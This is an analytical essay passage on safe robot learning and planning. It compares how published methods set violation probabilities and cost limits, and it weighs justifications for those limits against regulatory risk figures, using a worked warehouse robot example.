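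1. It samples many candidate sequences of movements, each ten steps long in the knot-tying task.
2. It simulates each sequence several times with the learned model, which consists of five neural networks. Where the networks disagree, the simulated runs spread out.
3. It discards a sequence if more than a share 1 − β of its simulated runs break the constraint.
4. It also discards a sequence if any simulated run ends far from the states from which the robot has completed the task before.
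5. It makes the first movement of the best remaining sequence and starts again.

In the knot-tying task, the robot must stay within a 1-centimetre tube around the demonstrated path. With β = 0.8, it keeps a sequence even if 20 percent of the sequence's simulated runs leave the tube. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that some risk was useful because the tube is so tight. A robot that rejects nearly every sequence gathers little data, so its model improves slowly. They therefore chose 20 percent partly to help the robot learn, and it isn't an estimate of how many violations a surgeon could accept.

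During about an hour of training, the robot succeeded in more than 75 percent of its 50 attempts, with occasional violations. Afterwards it tied all 20 knots it attempted, averaging 22 steps compared with 34 in the demonstrations. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent.

In a simulated navigation task with an obstacle, lowering β from 1 led to many more collisions. But a strict β doesn't guarantee few violations. When the surgical robot had to trace a figure of eight, a comparison method with β = 1 broke the constraint on nearly every attempt, while SAVED at β = 0.8 succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that because the other method planned 30 steps ahead instead of 10, it was unlikely to sample any sequence that stayed inside the tube, which left the filter with no acceptable candidate.

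Chen and colleagues apply the level to single actions of a learned policy while the robot is running. The robot learns two estimates. $V_C(s)$ is the chance of a future violation from the current state s, and $A_C(s,a)$ is how much action a would add to it. An action passes if

$$A_C(s,a)\le F\big(\alpha-V_C(s)\big),$$

where α is the permitted level and F is any concave function with F(q) ≤ q. Take F(q) = q and α = 0.2. If the current risk is 0.05, an action may add up to 0.15. If the current risk is 0.5, the action has to reduce it by at least 0.3, which may be more than any action can achieve. When the policy proposes an action that fails the test, a numerical optimiser adjusts it until it passes. On hardware this took an average of 1.9 adjustments for the arm and 6.8 for the humanoid.

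Over 50 episodes on each real robot, the arm averaged 0.24 collisions per episode and the humanoid 0.28, compared with 0.88 and 0.48 for the best competing method. The safeguarded robots completed 62 and 50 percent of their tasks. Ordinary PPO completed 86 and 64 percent but averaged 3.6 and 1.0 collisions per episode.

The average collision figures look close to the level of 0.2, but they don't show how many episodes had a collision. The arm's 12 collisions could have occurred across 24 percent of the episodes or all in one, so we can't tell whether it met its level.

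### Why obtained rates differ from requested ones

Shirai and colleagues ran each of their plans 1,000 times in simulation with random disturbances. The planner fixes all the controls in advance, so the robot can't correct itself. In one task, a box has to slide to a target without crossing a boundary just beyond it. The last column below, which follows from their formulas, shows how far inside the boundary the planned position has to stay, in standard deviations of the box's position.

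| Level requested | Rate obtained | Margin from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 2.2 standard deviations |
| 0.1 | 0.051 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 3.5 |
| 0.002 | 0.010 | 3.9 |

At the looser levels, the box violates its constraints much less often than the level allows. The planner uses the union bound, giving half the level to the contact conditions and half to the limits on position and speed, and divides each half evenly over the steps. With a level of 0.5, the boundary gets 0.0125 at every step. The box is near the boundary for only part of the movement, so the allowance for the other steps goes unused.

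At the strictest levels, the violation rate is higher than requested, at 2.7 times the requested level for 0.01 and 5 times for 0.002. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a plan that met its level would do this badly in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. Between the first row and the last, the requested level falls by a factor of 250, but the obtained rate falls by a factor of only 8.

Shirai and colleagues attribute the excess to contact. In their model, either two surfaces touch and a force acts between them, or there is a gap and no force. An uncertain gap is never exactly zero, so the planner accepts any gap up to a small ε. As a result, the simulated box can depart from the plan even without disturbances. Friction can also have several valid solutions for the same push. The box's position then doesn't follow the normal distribution that the planner uses to compute its margins.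 These errors are negligible at a level of 0.5, but not at 0.002.

The gap is smaller for the two arms moving a box. With the violation probability limited to 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the observed rates were 0.419, 0.317, 0.257 and 0.217. Chance could explain why the last rate exceeds its limit. But some of the simulated boxes ended up in the wrong place, which suggests that the planner's model is wrong here too and that the planner's conservatism partly hides the error. An observed rate close to the limit is therefore weak evidence that the model is right.

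A wrong noise model also causes larger relative errors at stricter levels. Suppose a planner keeps a robot away from a wall using a normal distribution, and the real noise is 1.5 times as large as assumed. A level of 0.1 then gives a true violation rate of 0.20, twice the level. A level of 0.01 gives 0.06, and a level of 0.001 gives 0.02, 20 times the level. A controller that looks accurate in experiments at 0.1 can therefore miss a level of 0.001 badly.

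The planner can also leave out a source of uncertainty. Dawson, Jasour and colleagues (2023), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for High-DOF Robots in Uncertain Environments*, consider robots with many joints, which know neither exactly where the obstacles are nor exactly where their own arms will go. They split the user's limit Δ into a part δ for the obstacles and a part γ for the robot's tracking error, with

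$$\gamma+\delta\le\Delta.$$

With Δ = 0.05, the planner might allocate 0.04 to the obstacles and 0.01 to tracking. A planner that accounts only for the obstacles would allocate the whole 0.05 to them, and tracking errors would add further risk.

Learned estimates also introduce errors. Chen and colleagues treat $V_C$ as the probability of a violation, but they discount future violations, so it understates distant risks. With γ = 0.99, a 50 percent chance of a collision 100 steps from now counts as 0.18, below their level of 0.2. The safeguard would not trigger a correction until the danger was closer.

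Planners that test action sequences by simulation have a related problem, because they pick the best of many candidates and some look safe by luck. If a robot simulates a sequence 20 times and the sequence has a 5 percent risk of violation, the robot sees no violations 36 percent of the time. So β = 1 in SAVED means the robot saw no violations in its simulations, but the true risk may be above zero.

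Brudermüller and colleagues compensate for this by requiring a lower collision rate in simulation than the level they want to meet. With 100 samples, a level of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, the binomial formula allows only one colliding sample instead of five. With a level of 0.2 it allows 13 instead of 20. They tested this with 200 samples on an obstacle that could be in any of three areas, and planned the movement 1,000 times at each level. The plans averaged a collision probability of 0.026 at a level of 0.05 and 0.164 at a level of 0.2. At the 0.2 level, 6.9 percent of the plans exceeded 0.2, slightly more than the 5 percent that the confidence setting allows. The safety margin shrinks with more samples. With 1,000 samples, a level of 0.05 allows about 38 collisions, or 3.8 percent.

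### Replanning on a real arm

In Brudermüller and colleagues' hardware experiment, the arm has to cross a conveyor belt while a box on the belt moves at 5 centimetres per second and changes direction at random. Three times a second, a camera locates the box and the planner computes a new three-second movement whose estimated collision probability must be at most η. The arm can pass in front of the box, pass behind it, or wait.

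They measured the share of 70 runs that had a collision. The share tended to rise with η but stayed low even when η was very high. The arm collided less often with η = 0.2 than with η = 0.1, which they attributed to the small number of runs. Even if every setting had 70 runs, a single collision would change its rate by 1.4 percentage points.

A larger test in simulation put a disc-shaped robot among four or five moving obstacles. The robot planned five seconds ahead and replanned four times a second. With η = 0.05, it had no collisions in 3,000 runs, which suggests the true collision rate was below about 0.1 percent, a fiftieth of η. With η = 0.8, about half the runs in the hardest of the three settings ended in a collision. A planner that avoided only the average predicted path of each obstacle did about as badly.

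Brudermüller and colleagues attribute the low rates to each plan covering a much longer time than the robot spends carrying it out. If the planner predicts a collision four seconds ahead, the robot has about 16 more chances to avoid it. They suggest that η = 0.4 offers a good balance in these simulations. Taken literally, that value would allow up to 40 percent of movements to end in a collision.

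Replanning can also have the opposite effect. If the warehouse robot planned ten decisions at a time with η = 0.01, every new plan would come with a fresh allowance, and the robot would take all 50 shortcuts, as it does when slack applies at each decision. Replanning helps the arm because the camera shows where the box is going in time for the arm to avoid it, but the warehouse robot gets no such warning.

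The hardware test also gives little evidence of how the method performs when the noise model is wrong. The researchers programmed the belt's random changes of direction, gave the planner the same probabilities, and ignored errors in the camera's measurements. A person crossing a warehouse, by contrast, follows no known distribution. The researchers acknowledge that a wrong model would be a limitation in practice, and they intend the method for situations where violations are "undesirable but not catastrophic".

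### Wider berths, slower movements and missing solutions

As the level gets stricter, a planner keeps the robot further from obstacles. Dawson and colleagues draw a region around each obstacle that contains it with probability 1 − ε, and keep the robot out of that region. If the obstacle's position is normally distributed in three dimensions, with the same standard deviation σ in each, the region extends the obstacle by

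$$2.8\,\sigma\ \ (\varepsilon=0.05),\qquad 3.4\,\sigma\ \ (\varepsilon=0.01),\qquad 4.0\,\sigma\ \ (\varepsilon=0.001).$$

With σ = 10 centimetres, the berth grows from 28 to 34 to 40 centimetres. Making the level 50 times stricter therefore adds only 12 centimetres, which matters little in an open hall. But if a robot 60 centimetres wide has to pass between a shelf and a person who are 95 centimetres apart, it has 35 centimetres to spare, so it can pass at the first two levels but not at the third.

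Keeping farther from obstacles also takes more time. In the simulation with an obstacle that could be in any of three areas, the robot's movement lasted an average of 2.8 seconds at η = 0.2, 3.2 at 0.1 and 4.7 at 0.05. In Shirai and colleagues' tasks, lowering the allowed violation probability moved the planned path farther from the boundary and increased the control effort.

A stricter level doesn't always reduce performance. Chen and colleagues varied α on a simulated task in which an arm reaches for a button beside a stationary obstacle:

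| Level α | Return | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | −221.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | −178.4 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | −138.4 | 0.0032 |
| 0.05 | −196.3 | 0.0028 |

Tightening α from 1 to 0.2 improved both return and safety. Tightening it further to 0.05 lowered the return and barely changed the cost. The returns varied by 60 to 87 between episodes, so the differences in return are uncertain, and the two lowest cost rates are too close to tell apart. The results support 0.2 as a good setting for this robot and task, but Chen and colleagues also used it in all their other experiments.

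At some point the planner finds no solution. Shirai and colleagues prove that a contact condition can hold with probability 1 − θ only if

$$\theta>2\Big(1-\Phi\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)\Big),$$

where ε is the accepted gap, σ is the standard deviation of the gap and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is six standard deviations wide, θ can't go below 0.0027. The sliding box has three contact conditions at each of 20 steps, and they share half the level, so the strictest joint level is 2 × 60 × 0.0027, or about 0.32. A user who asks this planner for 0.01 gets no plan at all, unless someone reduces the noise or accepts a larger gap. Accepting a larger gap makes the strict level feasible on paper, but it also lets the real movement depart further from the plan.

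Other planners return a movement even when none meets the level. Brudermüller and colleagues add a large penalty to any candidate with too many colliding samples, and the penalty grows with each extra collision. If every candidate is over the limit, the planner therefore tends to choose the one with the fewest collisions, and the robot moves with a risk above η. On the real arm, the candidates also included waiting in place. An owner who sets a violation probability should find out whether the robot stops or takes the least dangerous route when it can't meet the level, since both kinds of robot can have the same δ in their specifications.

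## Who justifies the numbers, and on what grounds

An owner who writes "δ = 0.01 per route" into a warehouse robot's specification may have to defend it to a safety inspector, an insurer or the people who work beside the robot. Researchers, engineers and regulators have defended such numbers on six main grounds: common practice, the point where extra safety stops helping, usefulness for testing algorithms, the price of avoiding harm, official risk figures, and the user's own choice. Some researchers prefer to set no number and instead ask for as much safety as possible.

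### Common practice

Algorithms can be compared fairly only under the same limit. Most published results use a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, so a new study should use 25 as well. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) does this on tasks with a speed limit and tasks where a robot has to reach a goal. It sets a limit of 25 for every baseline except RESPO, which aims for zero cost by design.

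The argument supports sharing a limit, but it doesn't support choosing 25 over 10 or 40. Defenders can reply that a benchmark limit was never a judgement about acceptable harm, and that Ray and colleagues left that judgement to the designer of each system. This reply is fair as long as the number stays in the benchmark, but it no longer holds if a robot builder copies 25 into a real specification because it is the default.

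A fair comparison requires well-tuned baselines as well as a shared limit. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, one baseline's return on a goal-reaching task fell to about zero when its policy's learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁶, with the same algorithm and limit. Comparing a new method with the badly tuned version would show a large difference that had nothing to do with safety.

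### The point where more safety stops helping

Ray and colleagues would set the cost limit at the saturation point, past which lowering the cost no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. If such a point exists, this is a strong justification, because the limit follows from facts about harm rather than from the requirements of an algorithm.

Nobody seems to have located the saturation point for any Safety Gym task, and the way Ray and colleagues measure harm during training makes it doubtful that 25 is one. They use the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps, rather than a measure that counts only the cost above the limit, because equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal amounts of risk. If that is right, going from 25 unsafe steps to 24 improves safety as much as going from 100 to 99, so 25 is not a saturation point. The same reasoning applies to the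 finished system, because a robot that knocks over a vase does the same damage after training as during it.

Some kinds of harm have a threshold below which further reduction adds little safety, as when a touch is already painless. ISO/TS 15066 (2016), the International Organization for Standardization's specification for robots that share a workspace with people, lists the highest permissible force and pressure for each part of the body. The pressure limits come from experiments on when contact starts to hurt. For a robot that presses on someone, the force limit is 140 newtons on the hand and 65 on the face. These figures cover how hard a robot may touch someone, not how often, so a designer could use them to decide which contacts count as a cost but would still have to choose how many to allow.

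For catastrophic harm, the right cost limit may be zero. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) accept positive limits for gradual costs such as wear or energy use. But they argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is meaningfully "acceptable" for robots near people, and that a positive limit there confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting.

### Limits that tell algorithms apart

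Benchmark builders want limits at which different algorithms get different results, so Li and colleagues scaled their limits to each task's difficulty. Tomilin and colleagues likewise let users of CRAX adjust the safety bound to make a task harder or easier.

Choosing cost limits for real machines by how hard they are to meet would allow the most harm in the tasks where harm is hardest to avoid. A robot's task in a warehouse aisle gets harder as more people cross it, so its limit would rise with the number of people at risk. Researchers also have to tighten a benchmark's limit as algorithms improve, to keep telling them apart, even though a collision does as much harm as before.

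The researchers who use this argument aren't proposing to put such robots among people, so the objection doesn't count against their benchmarks. But if a paper reports that a method "satisfies the safety constraint", readers can easily take that to mean the robot is safe.

### The price of avoiding harm

A cost limit implies a price for harm, and a designer can compare that price with others. The argument has three steps:

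1. The slope of the return-cost frontier at the chosen limit is the return that the designer gives up to avoid one more unit of harm.
2. Governments and companies already put explicit values on some of the same harms.
3. The limit is therefore reasonable if the two prices roughly agree. It is too strict if the slope is much higher than the explicit value and too loose if it is much lower.

In the warehouse where the shortcuts save between 0.1 and 5 minutes, a limit of 0.01 collisions per route implies that avoiding one collision is worth 4,000 to 4,100 minutes of delay. Suppose, for illustration, that a minute of delay costs the owner 50 pence and one collision in 1,000 is fatal. The owner then gives up about £2,000 to avoid a collision, or about £2 million to avoid a death.

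UK government economists use a value of roughly £2 million per death prevented when they appraise road schemes. The figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. By this test, the owner's limit is about right. The US Department of Transportation uses a value of more than $13 million. At that value no shortcut would be justified, because each would carry an expected loss of about $13 and save the owner at most £2.50.

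The result depends heavily on the fraction of collisions that are fatal. If one in 100 were fatal, the same limit would imply a price of only £200,000 per death. The calculation is impossible for most benchmark tasks, because their returns have no unit that can be converted into money.

Some researchers choose the maximum penalty weight from the return alone. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight fixed penalty weights, from 0.3 to 1,000, on each task. It then caps the Lagrange multiplier at the largest weight up to which the average return stays above 75 percent of the unpenalized return. The cap is 30 for a point robot that has to reach a goal and 10 for a car with the same task. In effect, this ranks return above safety, with a slack of 25 percent on return. If meeting the cost limit takes a multiplier above the cap, the agent exceeds the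 limit.

For a comparison method with a constant weight, the paper uses a stricter test. It takes the weight with the lowest violation rate among those whose return is at most two standard errors below the return without a penalty. Under this rule, more precise measurement could lead to a less safe agent. If the return without a penalty is 100 with a standard error of 5, weights with returns down to about 90 qualify. With four times as many training runs, the standard error would fall to 2.5 and the cutoff would rise to 95, which could exclude the safest weight that qualified before. On the car task no weight passed, and the paper uses the one that came closest, 0.3.

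These rules work as experimental procedure because they stop researchers from picking whichever weight makes their method look best, but they contain no information about how bad a violation is.

Even when its figures are good, the price argument has a deeper problem because it adds up everyone's gains and losses, so the owner's saved minutes can outweigh a worker's death. With a limit of 0.01 and 2,000 routes a year, the shortcuts save the owner £45,500 a year and cause 0.02 expected deaths, worth £40,000 at the UK value. The argument therefore favours the shortcuts, even though the workers run the risk and the owner receives the money.

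### Official risk figures

If a regulator has already set a numerical limit on people's exposure to a risk, a robot that creates that risk shouldn't exceed the limit. Ray and colleagues cite engineering practice, including NASA's safety requirements, to argue that safety should be a constraint. They don't take a number from that practice, and neither do the robotics groups that chose levels such as 0.1 or 0.2.

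Four documents contain examples of such numbers. AMC 25.1309 is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on aircraft systems. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems in general. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets out the approach to risk of Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The fourth is ISO/TS 15066.

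| Document | What it limits | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 25.1309 | each kind of catastrophic system failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour | past accident rates |
| IEC 61508 | dangerous failures of a safety function in frequent use | from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per hour, in four bands | the risk reduction that a hazard analysis calls for |
| HSE | one person's risk of death from work activities | 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, 1 in 10,000 for the public | comparison with other risks that people run |
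| ISO/TS 15066 | force and pressure of a single contact | for example, 140 newtons on the hand | mainly pain thresholds |

The aviation figure is derived from past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. The authorities wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a total of 1 in 10 million per flight hour for system faults. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them, which gives 1 in a billion per flight hour for each. The guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary, and a reader who thinks that an aircraft has 500 such failures can redo the calculation. The same equal division is used with the union bound to split a joint violation probability.

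The HSE figures are the easiest to apply to the warehouse. HSE regards a risk of death of more than 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable for workers in all but exceptional circumstances, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. To turn a yearly risk r into a violation probability per route, divide it by the number of routes per year n, the chance q that a collision is fatal, and the share s of collisions that involve the person in question:

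$$\delta=\frac{r}{n\,q\,s}.$$

If the robot completes eight one-hour routes on each of 250 days, n is 2,000. If ten people work there and are equally likely to be hit, s is 0.1.

| Yearly risk of death per person | δ per route if 1 collision in 1,000 is fatal | δ per route if 1 in 10,000 is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (upper limit for workers) | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10,000 (upper limit for the public) | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
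| 1 in a million (broadly acceptable) | 0.000005 | 0.00005 |

If one collision in 1,000 is fatal, the owner's δ of 0.01 gives each worker a 1-in-500 yearly risk of death, twice HSE's upper limit. The same δ was about right under the price argument. The results differ because the price argument is based on total harm, while HSE's limit applies to each individual's risk.

The figures in the first column are still calculated as if the robot were the only hazard. The workers also face forklifts and falling boxes, and if only a tenth of the allowance goes to the robot, each δ falls to a tenth of its value. The figures also depend on how collisions are spread among the workers. If half of all collisions involve one person at the loading dock, s is 0.5 for that person, and the upper limit for δ falls from 0.005 to 0.001.

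British law requires employers to keep risk below an upper limit and to reduce it further until more reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. In the warehouse, waiting instead of taking the best shortcut costs the owner £2.50 and avoids a one-in-a-million chance of a death, a benefit valued at £2. The cost isn't grossly higher than the benefit, so the robot has to wait there and at every other crossing. A δ of 0.005 would allow five shortcuts, but the owner couldn't justify any of them.

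The learned policy doesn't have to meet the risk limit by itself. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, requires by default that safety functions fail dangerously less than about once in a million hours. Suppose the warehouse robot has a separate emergency stop that meets this requirement and halts it whenever a person comes too close. If each failure of the stop leads to one collision before someone repairs it, failures cause at most about one collision in a million one-hour routes. That is below even the broadly acceptable 0.000005, however badly the learned policy drives. The stop can't prevent every collision, though, because someone may step out within the robot's braking distance.

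Engineers may object that these failure rates come from hardware, which breaks at random. IEC 61508 handles software mistakes differently, through requirements on how people develop and check the software. A learned policy is closer to software. If it misjudges an arrangement of boxes, it will tend to do so whenever that arrangement appears, so its hourly failure rate depends on how often workers stack boxes that way. This is a good reason not to claim a hardware component's failure rate for a learned policy. The objection doesn't weaken the HSE figures, which apply to a person's risk of death whatever its cause.

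### The user's choice

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, start from the fact that many people who apply learning algorithms are experts in their own field but not in statistics. Those people can recognise bad outcomes. They can't be expected to work out which penalty weight would prevent them. The user should therefore define the undesirable behaviour and the highest acceptable probability of it, and the algorithm's designer should guarantee the result. In symbols, an algorithm a that receives data D must satisfy

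$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where g measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it.

In one test, three standard methods for predicting university students' grades from entrance exams were applied to 43,303 students, and their predictions were too high for men and too low for women. A new method kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other with a probability of about 95 percent. A user of such a method has to choose both the 0.05 and the 95 percent, and the guarantee provides no basis for choosing them.

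In the other test, an algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The undesirable behaviour was returning a treatment that caused more low blood sugar than the current one. The new algorithm never did this in 200 trials. A standard algorithm often did, although its reward penalised low blood sugar.

This δ is the probability, over random draws of the data, that the algorithm returns a bad policy, not the probability of an accident during an episode. In the diabetes test, a policy counts as bad only if it is worse than the current one. If the warehouse robot now collides on 3 percent of its routes, a new policy that also collides on 3 percent would pass. With δ = 0.05, the chance of getting a policy with a higher collision rate would be at most 1 in 20. The owner can set this δ without knowing the current collision rate, which is convenient, but if the current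 robot is unsafe, being no worse is a weak reason to deploy a new policy.

Thomas and colleagues also say that their framework can't prevent harms that the user never thought of. By "user" they mean the person who creates the agent, who could be a scientist, a businessperson or a child with a robot kit. The framework would work just as well if the people at risk set g and δ, but it doesn't require that.

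### What bystanders are owed

Li and colleagues' highway-merging system uses rules drawn from "human knowledge" to turn the passenger's appetite for risk into a cost limit. A cautious passenger gets a small limit in heavy traffic and a medium one in light traffic. An aggressive passenger gets a medium limit in heavy traffic and a large one otherwise. Their explanation contradicts their table at one point by giving the aggressive passenger a small limit in light traffic. The drivers on the highway share the danger of a collision but have no say in the limit.

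The usual defence is that the passenger is the customer and bears the risk too. That justifies the passenger's share of the risk, but a driver in the next lane is also exposed and gains nothing from the passenger's faster merge. HSE's limits suggest stricter protection for such people. Its upper limit for members of the public is ten times stricter than the one for workers, because others impose the risk on the public in the wider interest of society, while workers have some say in their jobs and are paid for them.

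At a minimum, the passenger's preference should be able to tighten a limit that protects other drivers, but not loosen it. The designer or a regulator would set the ceiling, and someone would have to justify it on grounds other than the passenger's preference.

Another option is to ask the people at risk. Employers in Britain already have to consult their workers about health and safety. Li and colleagues' method, which learns a cost limit from labelled runs, could use labels from the warehouse's workers instead of paid annotators. But ten workers will rarely agree. If any of them can veto a limit, the limit will often be zero. If the majority decides, the person at the busiest crossing can be outvoted by nine colleagues who hardly ever meet the robot. Limits on individual risk avoid this because they apply to the most exposed person whatever the others prefer.

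### As much safety as possible

Skalse and colleagues see an advantage in ranking safety first rather than fixing a limit, because the designer doesn't have to guess how safe a policy can be. One objection is that lexicographic methods need a slack, so the designer still has to choose a number.

The strength of this objection depends on the slack's purpose. Slack that shrinks to zero during training, as in Skalse and colleagues' second family of algorithms, doesn't end up as an allowance for harm.

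Wagner and colleagues have a similar answer. Their method has a setting β, called the safety bias, and each update must achieve at least a fraction β of the largest cost reduction possible in that update. If the expected cost is 40 and one update could bring it down to 30, then β = 0.7 requires a reduction of at least 7, and the algorithm can use the remaining freedom to improve reward. They prove that in problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version reaches the lowest possible cost for every β above 0 and up to 1. For every β below 1, it also reaches the highest reward among the policies with that cost, which is the lexicographic optimum, so the choice of β in this range affects the course of training but not the final cost or reward.

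They also show why β shouldn't be 1. Suppose a useful aisle has one safe turn and one dangerous one. The fastest way to reduce harm is to stop entering the aisle, and a robot that always takes the fastest way never learns the safe turn. They prove that CPO gets stuck in this way in a small example.

A slack tolerance can therefore be a harmless setting. But a warehouse robot that gives safety strict priority waits at every crossing, so an owner who wants some punctuality needs a slack that stays above zero. That slack allows some harm, so it needs to be justified like any other such allowance.

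Refusing to accept collisions for the sake of punctuality doesn't remove the need to choose a violation probability. Wagner and colleagues would say that nobody should want to make that trade, which is a coherent position and, by the calculation above, also what British law would require in this warehouse. But in practice their algorithm approximates the idealised version, and they claim high levels of safety for it rather than perfect safety. Somebody still has to decide what probability of violation is low enough to put the robot to work.

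Strict priority may be most useful for measuring how often a robot still has collisions when it is trained for maximum safety first. If the rate is 0.004 per route, because people sometimes walk into the robot, a limit of 0.01 leaves 0.006 for the added risk of shortcuts. If the rate is 0.02, no choice of limit will lower it, and the owner has to change the building or the robot.

### What a documented justification would contain

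The aviation guidance shows the main thing a justification needs, which is a chain of reasoning that an outsider can check and redo with other assumptions. For the warehouse, suppose the owner lowers the robot's speed so that only one collision in 10,000 is fatal, and reserves a tenth of HSE's upper limit for the robot. The record could look like this:

| Item | Entry for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|
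| What counts as harm | contact with a person above the force limits in ISO/TS 15066 |
| Period | one route of 50 decisions, 2,000 routes a year |
| Limit | a chance of at most 0.005 of any such contact per route |
| Ground | a tenth of HSE's upper limit for workers, or a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 |
| Assumptions | one such contact in 10,000 is fatal; ten workers share the risk equally |
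| Lowest achievable risk | zero, if the robot waits at every crossing |
| Benefit | five shortcuts, which save 24 minutes per route |
| People at risk | the ten workers, with a note of who consulted them and what they said |
| Evidence | results of test routes, with an upper bound on the violation probability |
| If the robot can't meet the limit | it stops and calls a person |
| Changes | who may change the limit, and what requires a new calculation |

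Writing this down exposes weaknesses that are hard to see from the number alone. A limit of 0.005 allows ten contacts a year, or one per worker, and HSE's figures cover only deaths. At the lower speed, a shortcut carries 20 pence worth of expected fatal harm and saves up to £2.50, so the owner could argue that waiting costs grossly more than it is worth. But if the owner values an ordinary injury at £2,000, each shortcut also carries £2 worth of expected injuries, for a total of £2.20. The saving is then no longer grossly larger than the harm, so the argument for taking any shortcuts fails.

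The evidence may also be hard to get. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the probability of a contact is at most 0.005 per route takes 598 test routes without a contact, or about 75 working days.

The owner has to redo the calculation whenever the assumptions change. Ray and colleagues expect a learned constraint such as "do not physically strike a human" to carry over from one task to another, but the number attached to it carries over less easily. If the robot starts making 4,000 routes a year instead of 2,000, keeping the same yearly risk requires a limit of 0.0025 per route.
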